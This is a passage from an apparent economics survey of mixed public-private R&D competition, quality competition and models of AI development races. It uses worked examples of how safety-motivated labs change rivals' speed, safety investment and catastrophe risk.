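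Efforts can become complements in a race that continues until one lab wins. Suppose each lab chooses a success rate, where a rate of 0.20 a year means a lab working alone would take five years on average to succeed. The prize is worth 1, the labs discount the future at 5% a year, and a lab with a rate of x spends x²/0.56 a year for as long as the race lasts. At a rate of 0.20, it spends about 7% of the prize each year.

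A lab that wins gains the prize but gives up its place in the race, which had some value of its own because the lab might have won later. Call that value U. The lab raises its rate until

marginal cost of effort = 1 − U.

A faster rival lowers U, the value of still being in the race, because the rival will probably win soon. The lab then gains more from winning now, so it speeds up. This effect is absent from the one-shot race, where a lab that fails gets nothing whatever its rival does. A stronger rival there only makes a lab's success more likely to end in a coin toss.

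The public lab follows a similar rule, with U replaced by the value of the whole race to society. That value includes both labs' expected profits, so the public lab has less reason to hurry.

| | Private lab's rate | Other lab's rate | Average wait (years) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two private labs | 0.200 | 0.200 | 2.5 | 0.571 |
| One private, one public | 0.178 | 0.106 | 3.5 | 0.621 |
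| First best | 0.096 | 0.096 | 5.2 | 0.657 |

The table shows all three of Delbono and Denicolò's results. When the public lab slows down, the private lab slows down by nearly a quarter as much. The private lab also speeds up when the public lab does. If the innovation's value to society is five times the prize, two private labs are too slow. A public lab then chooses a rate of 0.242, and the private lab speeds up to 0.207.

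The difference between these two races matters to an AI lab that wants the whole industry to slow down, because competitors partly cancel its restraint in one and add to it in the other. Real AI development has features of both. Developers commit money to data centers years in advance, as in the one-shot race, but they also adjust their research spending as they see how close others are. Neither race allows for the fact that a company that comes second usually stays in business.

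Both examples also hold the number of labs fixed. In each model, a private lab's profit depends only on the total competition from other labs, so with free entry, new labs would offset a public lab's slowdown almost one for one, as new firms do in output markets. Whether efforts are substitutes or complements would then hardly matter.

### Choosing how large a step to attempt

Ishibashi and Matsumura (2006), in *R&D competition between public and private sectors*, studied a public research institute competing with a private firm when both choose how large an innovation to pursue as well as how much to spend on research. According to Poyago-Theotoky, they found that the institute pursues too small an innovation and spends too much on research compared with the social optimum, but still argued against privatizing it.

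Other papers describe the result differently. *Cournot vs. Bertrand in mixed markets with R&D* (Basak and Wang, 2019) also reports that the public firm overspends, but Bontems and Vercammen list the article among those in which a public firm raises welfare by slowing the race.

A public lab can spend too much by the planner's standard and still slow the race. In the race that continues until somebody wins, the public lab's rate of 0.106 is above the planner's 0.096 but far below the 0.200 that a private lab would choose in its place. The public lab overspends because its rival is still racing, which makes the race as a whole less valuable and waiting less attractive. Replacing it with a profit maximizer would make matters worse. That would explain how a finding of overspending could be consistent with an argument against privatization, although the labs in this example can't choose the size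 of the innovation.

The finding about innovation size is harder to apply to AI. In a model where larger innovations are more valuable, a small step counts as a defect. A safety-motivated lab might prefer several small advances to one large one, because it can test the system after each one.

### What rivals can take from public research

Delbono and Denicolò's results depend on strong patents. Poyago-Theotoky's survey describes the author's 1998 model, in which firms can easily imitate an innovation. Each private firm would then rather wait and copy than pay for the research itself, so private firms underinvest. A public firm doesn't mind if others benefit from its work, so it can correct the underinvestment. Gil Moltó, Poyago-Theotoky and Zikos note in *Public Policy towards R&D in a Mixed Duopoly with Spillovers* that making imitation easy can reverse almost all of Delbono and Denicolò's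 results.

The one-shot race gives a similar reversal. If v stays at 0.5 and r at 1 but the loser can copy the winner, any success earns each lab half the prize. Two private labs then choose an effort of only 0.20 each, and their chance of success falls from 0.64 to 0.36. If one of the labs is public, it chooses 0.43 and the private lab chooses 0.14, which raises the chance of success to 0.51 and welfare from 0.140 to 0.153. The public lab therefore raises total effort here instead of lowering it as it did when the prize was secure, even though the innovation is worth the same to society in both cases.

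Economists disagreed about whether public research encourages or discourages private research. In his dissertation, *Essays on Mixed Oligopoly and Agricultural R&D*, Naseem (2002) attributes the contradictory results to models that did not distinguish between two ways a private firm can benefit from public research. The firm may be able to take over the public lab's finished innovation and profit from it, or it may learn something that makes its own research more productive.

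If the private lab in the one-shot race can use the public lab's innovation for free and earn the full prize from it, it earns v whenever either lab succeeds. Its best response becomes v(1 − y), which lowers its effort at any given level of public effort. When r is 1, this eliminates overinvestment because the private lab no longer gains by beating the public one. Both labs choose 0.33, which is the first best. When r is 1.8, the private lab's effort drops to 0.09, the public lab raises its own to 0.82, and welfare is 0.412, slightly less than the 0.416 from two private labs. Success is much more likely, but the public lab does almost all the work at a high and rising cost.

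Suppose instead that the private lab can't use the public innovation but learns from public research, so that each unit of its effort yields 1 + y times as much chance of success. Its best response is then v(1 + y)(1 − y/2), so public research encourages private research until y reaches a half. Beyond that, private effort falls because the growing likelihood that the public lab will also succeed outweighs the benefit of learning from it.

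Openness can therefore either slow an AI lab's rivals or speed them up. Publishing a finished model that rivals can sell weakens their reason to build a similar one, while publishing methods that help them with their own models may speed them up. A safety-motivated lab that wanted to slow its rivals would have some reason to publish finished models rather than methods, unless the models also served as a starting point for further research.

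Naseem's main application is agriculture, where public institutions did most of the research in the first half of the twentieth century. In the 1960s, 94% of private agricultural research went into machinery, chemicals, and post-harvest handling and processing, where companies could most easily capture the returns. Stronger intellectual property rights and advances in biotechnology later drew companies into plant breeding and other work previously done mostly by public institutions. By the mid-1990s, private spending was well above public spending.

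Public and private teams competed directly in basic research when they raced to sequence the human genome and, to a lesser extent, the rice genome. Naseem models this as a two-stage race, because a sequence is mainly useful for the research that follows it. The winner doesn't take everything, and profits in the second stage depend on what each lab spent in the first. In this model, a mixed race, a private race or a monopoly can each produce the most research, and Naseem derives the conditions under which each does.

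The dissertation also examines why public and private labs form so few partnerships when official policy encourages them, a subject Naseem and Oehmke (2006) return to in *Spillovers, Joint Ventures and Social Welfare in a Mixed Duopoly R&D Race*. The one-shot race suggests part of an answer. Suppose the two labs could sign a contract to choose the first-best efforts, with the prize still going to the winner. When r is 1.8, the private lab would agree, because its expected profit would rise from 0.063 to 0.069. When r is 1, it would refuse, because its expected profit would fall from 0.092 to 0.083. It already benefits from the public lab's restraint, and the contract would require it to hold back too. In that case, the contract would need to include a payment to the private lab, even though the purpose of the contract is to curb that lab's excessive effort.

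### The price after the race

In the examples above, the innovation has the same social value whichever lab wins. Bontems and Vercammen also consider the case where its social value depends on the winner, because a private winner charges a monopoly price while a public winner supplies the innovation at cost.

If the demand curve is a straight line and further copies cost nothing to make, a monopolist collects half of the value that buyers could have had and leaves them a quarter. The last quarter is lost because some people don't buy at the monopoly price. If the monopolist's profit is 0.5, as in the one-shot race, the innovation is worth 0.75 to society when a private lab wins and 1 when a public lab does.

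Two private labs again choose 0.40 each, which gives welfare of 0.320. If one of the labs is public, it chooses 0.72, the private lab chooses 0.32, and welfare rises to 0.448. The public lab now has an extra reason to try hard, because if both labs succeed, winning the coin toss lets it prevent a monopoly. The best subsidy for two private labs would raise welfare only to 0.321, because their efforts were already nearly right and the subsidy doesn't affect the price. The main argument of Bontems and Vercammen's draft is that a public lab can correct both the amount of research and the price of the result, while a research subsidy can correct only the amount.

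Naseem cites a 1985 study by Butler and Marion that fits this account. They found little decline in competition among American seed companies after a 1970 law gave breeders exclusive rights to new plant varieties, and they credited public institutions that released unprotected varieties.

Most of the welfare gain here comes from what the public lab does after it wins. A safety-motivated lab that pays for its research by selling access to its models can't supply them at cost, and it may have reasons not to release its most capable ones. If it charges what a private lab would, the gain falls to the much smaller amounts in the earlier table.

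### Research that lowers costs

In much research, several firms can find ways to make the same product more cheaply without preventing each other from succeeding, so they aren't racing for a single prize. Gil Moltó and colleagues study this kind of research in a duopoly where marginal costs rise with output. Each firm first chooses how much to cut its unit cost through research, then how much to produce. Each firm also gets a share β of its rival's cost reduction for free.

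The table shows how much each firm's own research reduces its cost when there are no subsidies. The figures are for a market where the initial unit cost is more than 1 and the highest price anyone would pay is 1 above that cost.

| Spillover share β | Each of two private firms | Private firm in mixed duopoly | Public firm in mixed duopoly | Total, both private | Total, mixed | Total, first best |
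|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.108 | 0.150 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.335 | 0.522 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.353 | 0.190 | 0.449 | 1.000 |

Two private firms do too little research in every row, even without spillovers, because they ignore what buyers gain from lower costs. The public firm raises total research in every row, most where spillovers are largest. Private firms do less research as β rises because more of the benefit goes to a competitor, while the public firm does more because its objective includes the benefit to its rival.

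Whether the two firms' research efforts are substitutes or complements also depends on spillovers. When one firm cuts its costs, it takes sales from the other, which then has fewer units on which to save money and does less research. But a spillover also lowers the other firm's cost, so it sells more and gains more from further research. Gil Moltó and colleagues find that efforts are substitutes for both firms when the spillover parameter β is below 0.17 and complements for both when it is above 0.33. In between, the public firm does more research when the private firm does more, but the private firm does less when the public firm does more.

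Even when the firms' research efforts are complements, a public firm may not encourage its rival to do more research. At β = 0.5, the private firm does less research when it competes with the public firm than when it competes with another private one. The public firm's research encourages the private firm to do more, but the public firm also produces more once the research is done, which leaves the private firm with fewer sales. This second effect doesn't arise in a pure race, because nobody sells anything until there is a winner.

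If the government also subsidizes research, the best subsidy in this model is positive at every level of spillovers and rises with β. It is higher in the mixed duopoly than in the private one. The subsidy has no direct effect on the public firm, for which it is only a transfer, but it changes how much research the private firm does, and the public firm responds. Even with the best subsidy in each market, privatization lowers welfare at every level of spillovers. But Poyago-Theotoky reports that in a 2020 extension of the model with many private firms, privatization raises welfare if there are enough of them, as De Fraja and Delbono found for output.

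Basak and Wang find that the public firm invests more than the private one when their products are substitutes, whether the firms compete on price or quantity. In their model neither firm learns from the other's research, although they describe the private firm as free-riding on public investment. For identical products and quantity competition, their formulas give the same figures as the table's first row, where β is zero. In that case the private firm invests less because it produces less and so gains less from a lower unit cost.

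The private firm is sometimes the more innovative one. Poyago-Theotoky describes a 1994 model by Nett in which the public firm maximizes output subject to breaking even, and the private firm invests more to survive against such an aggressive competitor. Zhang and Zhong later found that relatively strong spillovers reverse this result. Basak and Wang report that Bárcena-Ruiz changed the public firm's objective in Nett's model to a weighted sum of consumer surplus and profits, and found that the public firm could then innovate more than the private firm.

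Research that makes AI models cheaper to train or run is probably closer to this model than to a patent race, since many developers can improve their methods at once and ideas spread quickly between them. A lab that pursued welfare in the standard sense would then do more of this research than its competitors and share the results. But cheaper training also makes dangerous systems cheaper to build, so the spillovers that justify extra research in the model could give a safety-motivated lab a reason to do less of it or to keep its methods secret.

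## Quality competition as a model of safety investment

A safety-motivated lab can also spend money to make its systems safer, and its rivals may or may not follow. Economists can analyze this with existing models of quality competition if safety works like product quality, a feature that every buyer would like more of at a given price. In most of these models, firms choose quality first and prices afterwards, since a price is much easier to change than a product.

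### Which firm offers the higher quality

Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a private firm tends to choose the wrong quality even if it sells at cost. Quality should suit the average buyer, because a better product benefits all buyers. A profit maximizer instead chooses the quality that suits the buyer who is barely willing to buy, because only that buyer's decision affects its sales.

Laine and Ma (2017), in *Quality and competition between public and private firms*, ask whether a public firm can correct this. Each buyer takes one unit, and a buyer who pays p for quality q gains vq − p, where v varies between buyers. In one of their examples, v is uniformly distributed from 10 to 11. If a unit of quality q costs q²/2 to make, the ideal quality for each buyer equals that buyer's v.

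| | Lower quality | Higher quality | Price above unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two private firms | 9.75 | 11.25 | 0.75 |
| One private, one public | 10.25 | 10.75 | 0.25 |
| First best | 10.25 | 10.75 | |

Two private firms choose very different qualities so that they compete less on price. A public firm sets its price so that the difference between the two prices equals the difference in cost, which leads each buyer to the right product. The private firm still chooses a higher quality than its marginal buyer wants, because this raises the public firm's price. In this example, it chooses its average customer's ideal quality because buyers happen to be spread evenly. Laine and Ma find that for most other distributions, both qualities are too high or both are too low.

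Either firm can offer the higher quality. Laine and Ma note that the best universities in the northeastern United States are private, while American public nursing homes are better than private ones. Poyago-Theotoky describes a model of schools by Brunello and Rocco in which voters choose the public school's standard. The private school has the higher standard when the model uses figures for the United States, and the public school does when it uses figures for Italy. A firm that maximizes welfare therefore won't necessarily offer the best product.

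### When the private firm follows and when it retreats

Suppose the public firm in the example starts with the lower quality and commits to raising it, which attracts the private firm's least demanding customers. The private firm's remaining customers value quality more, so that firm raises its own quality by a third of a unit for each unit the public firm adds. When public quality reaches 10.50, private quality is 10.83. If the public firm goes any higher, the private firm does better by dropping to 10.17 and serving the buyers who care least about quality. Laine and Ma show that there is always one level of public quality at which the private firm makes this switch.

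A 2008 model by Ishibashi and Kaneko gives a different result. *Privatization neutrality with quality and subsidies* (Kuo, Lai and Ueng, 2019) sets out the model's equations. All buyers value quality equally but prefer different firms for other reasons, such as location. Quality has a fixed cost, like the cost of designing a product, that doesn't depend on how many units the firm sells. In an example where quality q costs q² and buyers' other preferences are fairly strong, the best quality for each firm is 0.25. Two private firms choose 0.17 each. If one of them is public, it chooses 0.20 and the private firm chooses 0.60.

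The private firm invests so much more in quality because the public firm matches its price. When the private firm improves its product, both prices rise by the full value of the improvement, so it earns more per sale and also gains customers. But when the public firm raises its quality, the private firm's best response is to cut its own, again by a third of a unit for each unit, because it would have fewer customers to spread the fixed cost over. So in this example, the presence of a public firm raises the private firm's quality, but improvements to the public firm's product reduce it. The private firm's high spending isn't good for society, since welfare is lower than with two private firms.

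How rivals respond to an AI developer's safety spending therefore depends partly on whether the cost is fixed or rises with use. Checking every answer with another AI system adds to the cost of each use, as quality does in Laine and Ma's model. Testing and safety training before release are mostly fixed costs, and for these the second economic model suggests that a developer may do less when a competitor improves.

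### Regulated prices and motivated providers

Governments often set the prices that hospitals and schools receive. With a regulated price, Kuo and colleagues' equations imply that the private firm's quality doesn't depend on the public firm's. However good the public firm is, an extra customer earns the private firm the same margin (the regulated price minus the unit cost), and a given improvement in quality attracts the same number of customers. In the example, the private firm's quality is always one-eighth of the margin, so a margin of 2 yields the best quality of 0.25, and a margin of 1 yields half that.

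Hospital models often give the public provider a motive other than welfare. Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe (2017), in *Location Choice and Quality Competition in Mixed Hospital Markets*, assume that the public hospital cares partly about its patients' benefit and partly about profit. Letting a private hospital enter typically raises quality, but the entrant locates at the edge of the market to avoid costly quality competition. In a model by Herr (2011), the public hospital cares about its market share as well as its profit. Privatizing it can raise welfare, depending on the weight it gives to market share and the difference in the hospitals' costs.

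Ghandour (2021), in *Public-Private Competition in Regulated Markets*, finds that more competition can raise or lower the quality of a partly motivated public provider, and that there is more scope for private quality to fall. Poyago-Theotoky describes a related model by Ghandour and Straume with a public hospital and two private hospitals, one publicly funded and one not. In that model, a higher regulated price raises quality at one or both private hospitals but lowers it at the public one.

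### When safety behaves like quality

In all these models, buyers can see quality before they buy, value it, and bear the losses themselves when it is poor. The results apply to safety only if it meets the same conditions.

Customers can often judge how reliable an AI system is in their own work, but they can't easily tell how it would behave in a rare and dangerous situation. If they can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one, a lab that spends more on safety has higher costs and no more sales. A trustworthy label could help. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could bid for a label that guaranteed their data wouldn't leak. In theory, people who used the personalized AI service should have paid less for the label than those who didn't. They paid more, and on average more than it was worth to them financially. This result may not carry over to AI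 safety labels, because the label in the experiment protected the person who paid for it and removed all uncertainty, which the paper warns many real labels can't do.

Safety might bring in customers without letting a lab charge each of them more. In the survey reported in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), with about 2,400 usable answers, people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for an AI service. Among those willing to pay, trust did not predict the amount. The survey measured trust in AI generally, so it doesn't show that customers would switch to a safer developer. A choice experiment could test that more directly. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) uses people's choices between AI plans that differ in price and in how they handle data to put a dollar value on each feature. Those features concern the user's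 own privacy and the sponsored content in answers, but the same method could include protections for other people.

Different types of safety protect different people. An unreliable system mostly harms the customers who use it, so they have good reason to pay for reliability. They have less reason to pay for protection against misuse, because the victims are mostly other people and some customers would prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. A company may still fear fines or bad publicity if its chatbot helps a fraudster.

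Catastrophe risk falls on everyone, so it hardly affects what a buyer will pay. If one customer's switch to a safer lab reduced expected harm by 100 dollars, spread equally over 8 billion people, that customer's share of the benefit would be about a millionth of a cent. The firm in Spence's model chooses quality to suit one of its buyers, but with catastrophe risk, even a firm that suited all of its buyers perfectly would ignore nearly all of the harm.

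### Who pays for safety in an AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) studies safety problems that customers partly pay to avoid, such as toxic output and unqualified advice. It does not cover catastrophe. In its setup, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The provider and the companies all maximize profit.

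The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each company over an access fee. Each company next decides how much further safety training to pay for, and finally how much to sell. Only the companies bear the cost of accidents, through fines and lost reputation. The provider benefits from safety indirectly, because companies will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

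If the provider uses n units of training data and a company adds k, that company's level of safety is

k + n^ρ.

The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for a particular company's purpose. The company's cost per unit sold is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where b measures how costly accidents are and β how quickly training reduces them. Each company has a target level of safety at which more data would cost as much as it saved. It adds whatever the provider's training leaves undone, so the provider's contribution crowds out the company's own one for one until it reaches the target.

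For example, suppose ten companies each have a safety target of 8, ρ is one half, and each unit of data costs 1, except the first, which comes free with the model. The companies pay by subscription and have the same bargaining power as the provider. The provider then uses 6.25 units, which gives every company a safety level of 2.5, and each company adds the remaining 5.5. If the provider and the companies could coordinate, the provider would use 25 units, which gives a level of 5, and each company would add only 3. Every company reaches 8 in both cases, but coordination would reduce the total cost from 60.25 to 54. Without coordination, the provider uses too little data because it receives only half of what its training saves the companies.

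A safety-motivated provider would find it hard to make these systems safer. It would have to use more than 64 units, ten times as many as the profit maximizer, before any company's level rose above 8, and up to that point it would only save the companies money.

Competition among the companies has a stronger effect. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, so each invests more than would maximize the industry's total profit. With ten companies whose products are fairly close substitutes (above about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1), investment exceeds the level that maximizes market welfare, a measure that excludes harm to consumers from accidents. Adding competitors doesn't always help, because each company then sells less and gains less from lower costs, which reduces its target.

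Tsoy also considers the case where another provider could enter. Companies can then refuse a high fee more credibly, so the fee and the provider's profit fall. The provider's best level of safety investment doesn't change, because the alternative doesn't affect how much an extra unit of training is worth to the companies. If the entrant would offer the same level of safety, the provider makes a profit only if it has enough clients to share the cost of its training (more than two, in the example).

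An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has the same effect on fees if companies use it only as a bargaining threat. If they adopt it, they lose the provider's contribution and must do all the further safety training themselves. In the example, they would still reach 8, but at a total cost of 70. If the provider would have exceeded the companies' target, switching to the open-weight model makes their systems less safe.

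These results are less reassuring about competition between providers than they seem. When Tsoy extends the model to several providers, each is matched with its clients before it chooses its level of safety, so it can't win clients by being safer. This rules out the main way a high-safety lab might lead its rivals to invest more in safety. Tsoy concludes that investment would stay the same, but this seems to require that each provider keep as many clients as before. If two providers shared the ten companies equally, each one's training would fall from 6.25 units to 1.56 under the same formula, because the training would benefit fewer clients.

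Making the provider liable for accidents may not help either. If the law only moves some of the existing liability from the companies to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody's investment changes. A minimum safety standard never reduces total investment in Tsoy's model, but in a 2025 model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, a weak standard could backfire. A very strict standard can still drive the provider out of the market.

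### A selling point or a niche

Ishibashi and Matsushima (2012), in *Should Public Sectors Be Complements of Private Sectors?*, divide buyers into those who accept only high quality and those who care little about it. In their model, private firms offer high quality and the public firm offers low quality. A safety-motivated lab would reverse these roles by offering high safety, and whether its rivals matched it would depend on the sizes of the two groups of buyers.

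Suppose there are 100 customers, each worth 10 to the developer that serves them, and safeguards cost 3 per customer. The safety-motivated lab serves everyone who insists on safeguards, and a rival serves the rest. If 60 customers insist, the rival can win half of them by adding safeguards to its product. It would gain 300 from the 30 new customers and pay 210 to protect all 70 of its customers, so it adds the safeguards. If only 20 insist, it would gain 100 from 10 new customers and pay 270 to protect all 90, so it doesn't add them and the lab keeps all 20.

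The rival might also sell two versions. If 20 customers insist on safeguards, it could sell a protected version to the ten it wins and earn an extra 70, while its other 80 customers keep using the unprotected one. A safety lab is more likely to raise standards across the market when the safeguards are part of the underlying model and expensive to remove. If the harms fall mainly on the customer, a lab that serves only a niche still protects the people who chose it. It protects them much less against a catastrophe, because they are also exposed to the systems that everyone else uses.

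## AI race models: catastrophe risk in place of consumer surplus

A lab whose sole aim is to prevent a catastrophe cares who wins the race only because some winners would be more careless than others, so it doesn't mind losing to a rival that is just as careful. Unlike the public firm in the standard models, it gains nothing from extra output as such. Most models of AI races assume that labs want to win, but we can add a lab with this objective and see what it achieves.

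Nearly all of these models assume that precautions slow development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious ones. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the version in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has a capability, which is its speed without precautions, and precautions reduce that speed. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety alone determines the chance of disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's victory compared with a disaster.

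Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The trailing team drops every precaution, so the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead allows if it is to win. With a lead of 0.3, on a scale where 1 is complete safety, the chance of disaster is 0.7. If the trailing team instead cared only about avoiding disaster, it would take every precaution, and the leader could do the same and still win.

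### A race with one safety lab

A small example, which comes from no published model, shows what a different objective does when the labs start out equal. Each lab i picks a speed sᵢ between 0 and 1 and wins the race with probability sᵢ/S, where S is the total speed of all the labs. If it wins, it causes a catastrophe with probability sᵢ. A profit lab maximizes its chance of winning safely,

sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)/S,

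and a safety lab minimizes the chance of a catastrophe, whoever causes it,

(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)/S.

Two profit labs each choose a speed of 0.333, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.333. If a safety lab replaces one of them, it chooses 0.094, the remaining profit lab slows to 0.227, and the risk falls to 0.188. The safety lab's best speed is about 41% of its rival's, because its rival would be certain to win if it stopped altogether, and its own victory would be as dangerous as its rival's if it matched its rival's speed.

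About three-fifths of the reduction in risk comes from the profit lab slowing down in response. If it had kept its speed at 0.333, the risk would have fallen only to 0.276. It slows down because speeds are strategic complements for a profit lab in this model, meaning that the slower its competitors are, the less it gains by giving up safety for speed.

The same reaction works against a safety lab that joins the race without replacing anyone. The two profit labs now face more competition, so each speeds up from 0.333 to 0.372. The safety lab chooses a speed of 0.167, and the risk is 0.334, slightly higher than without it. If the profit labs had not reacted, the risk would have fallen to 0.300.

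| Profit labs in the race | Risk with no other lab | Risk if a safety lab joins | Risk if another profit lab joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.386 | 0.429 |

A profit-maximizing lab with no rivals can go as slowly as it likes, so a safety-motivated lab that joins it starts a race. When many labs are already racing, a safety-motivated lab does some good by joining, because the others are already going nearly as fast as they ever would and it sometimes wins in their place.

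Whether a safety lab has joined a race or replaced a rival depends on what would have happened without it. If its founders and investors would otherwise have backed a third profit lab, the risk would have been 0.400, and the safety lab has lowered it to 0.334. If they would have stayed out of AI, the safety lab has not lowered the risk. As with free entry in output markets, a safety lab that at first adds to the number of competitors may later turn out to have taken another entrant's place.

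A safety lab does better if it can commit to its speed before the others choose theirs. Against one profit lab, committing to a speed of 0.01 would slow the rival to 0.090 and cut the risk to 0.082. Against two, the best commitment is about 0.075, which gives a risk of 0.327. This is only slightly below the 0.333 without the safety lab, because the two profit labs still compete with each other.

These results depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that nothing is lost by waiting, which is why a lone profit lab takes no risk and why the safety lab never weighs safety against the benefits of having AI sooner. The second is that only the winner's care affects the risk, so a safety lab that beats a careless rival removes the danger entirely. The example also assumes that a profit lab finds a catastrophe no worse than losing. If each lab instead has other business, worth as much as the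 prize, that only a catastrophe would destroy, two profit labs produce a risk of 0.200. Replacing one of them with a safety lab still reduces the risk far more than adding a safety lab does, to 0.098 rather than 0.198.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms compete, each spends a larger share on speed. Dividing the same total resources among more firms therefore makes AGI arrive sooner and raises the chance that it ends in catastrophe once it arrives.

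In their model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors teach, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so if others are racing anyway, it may as well try to win. On this account, a company's leaders can sincerely warn about AI and ask for common rules while spending billions to build it.

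The critical number also determines whether extra resources are dangerous. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Above the critical number, it also raises the risk of doom, but in a market with few firms, they may spend enough of the extra on safety to reduce that risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated market, so Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors and giving each more support.

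Commitment works much as it does in the speed example. If one firm can convincingly promise to go slower and invest more in safety, its competitors slow down too, and all the firms may be better off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that cautious public entry can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that puts safety before speed offers a safer route to the technology and encourages private competitors to be more careful.

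In the speed example, private labs become more careful only if the public project replaces one of them. A project that joins the race without replacing a lab always makes them hurry, though it may still lower the risk by sometimes winning. A government that wants private labs to be more careful and its own project to sometimes win therefore has reason to use researchers and chips that private labs would otherwise have used, rather than add to the industry's total.

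### When the least careful lab sets the risk

A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player chooses how far to loosen the restraints on its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, which improves the player's chance of winning a prize. But if anyone exceeds an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk therefore depends only on the least careful player. Every player ends up with a working product, unlike in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where only one team's AI comes into use.

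A player that is more careful than another can loosen its restraints to match without adding to the risk, and doing so makes it stronger. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level of restraint, however differently they value the prize. The most eager player sets that level, because it has the most to gain from loosening its restraints further.

Suppose each player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, risk rises in proportion to strength, and a 10% advantage in strength improves a player's odds of winning by a third. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% with two players, 6.1% with three and 3.4% with ten. Polborn's formula gives 2.6% for ten, but it accounts only for small changes in strength, and at 2.6% a player would gain by doubling its strength. The risk falls with more players because a small lead is less likely to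 win against many rivals, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player however many there are.

If strength matters more, the risk can be much greater. When a 10% advantage multiplies the odds by 17, two players with the same values accept a 42% chance of catastrophe. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a player that holds back alone gives up strength without making anybody safer.

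This result is discouraging for a lab that cares about safety but also needs customers. If the lab values winning even slightly, it ends up exactly as reckless as its most eager rival, and the risk is no lower than if it had cared much less about catastrophe. The result holds only if every player puts some value on winning. Polborn's example of a player who puts no value on winning is Arthur Compton, a physicist and leader of the American atomic bomb project, who wrote that Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of mankind. But even Compton later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million that the bomb would destroy all life.

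A lab with no interest in winning can help in this model, but its best strategy depends on the number of rivals. Against one rival, it can give up its strength, and the rival then wins while taking almost no risk. Against two, giving up its strength leaves the rivals racing each other, and the risk stays at 6.7%. It can lower the risk to 6.1%, but only by becoming as strong and as reckless as the rivals, so that each rival has less to gain from a small lead. That would be a strange policy for a safety lab, and it would do harm if every lab's recklessness added to the danger.

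### When every lab adds to the danger

In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the risks from different labs do add up. Labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's value. Three racing labs get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. They would take 69 months, with a 6% chance, under a common rule that maximizes their joint value. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model doesn't estimate the actual danger.

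The gap arises because a lab weighs what it gains by finishing a month sooner against only its own share of the added danger. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum over time of the monthly rate of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the labs accept one more month of delay if it reduces this sum by at least 0.0025, whereas a racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the contest for the prize. If the prize didn't depend on speed, the labs would take 55 months, with a 12% chance of catastrophe.

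Risk rises with the number of labs here, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

Polborn and Gan agree more than their conclusions suggest. Let R be the value of the prize divided by what a losing lab would still have to lose in a catastrophe, and let N be the number of labs. With a fixed hazard per lab, the reward for extra speed in Gan's model is proportional to

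(N − 1)R / (N(N + R)),

and the same expression appears in Polborn's condition for equilibrium. If R is 1 or less, as Polborn assumes, it never rises when another lab joins. Gan sets R at 3, and it then peaks at three labs. If a losing lab has nothing left to lose, as in the first version of the speed example, it rises with every new lab.

Much of the disagreement about the number of labs is therefore about how much worse a catastrophe would be for a lab than losing the race. An investor who would lose everything either way has a very high R, while a founder who expects to die in the catastrophe has a low one. It may be hard to tell whether a company's decisions reflect the investor's interests or the founder's.

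Adding up the labs' risks also changes how a safety lab can reduce harm. In the speed example, it prevents harm by winning in place of a careless rival. In Gan's model, the rival's research is dangerous even if the rival loses, so beating it does not reduce that danger. The safety lab's own research only adds to the risk, and the lab can reduce the danger from others only by getting them to slow down.

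### Whether rivals slow down too

In the speed example, a profit lab always slows down when a competitor does. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. When one of N equal labs slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the stake that each lab keeps even if it loses. Otherwise they speed up. With two labs, the rival always slows. With three, the others slow only if the prize is more than three times the stake, and with four, only if it is more than eight times the stake.

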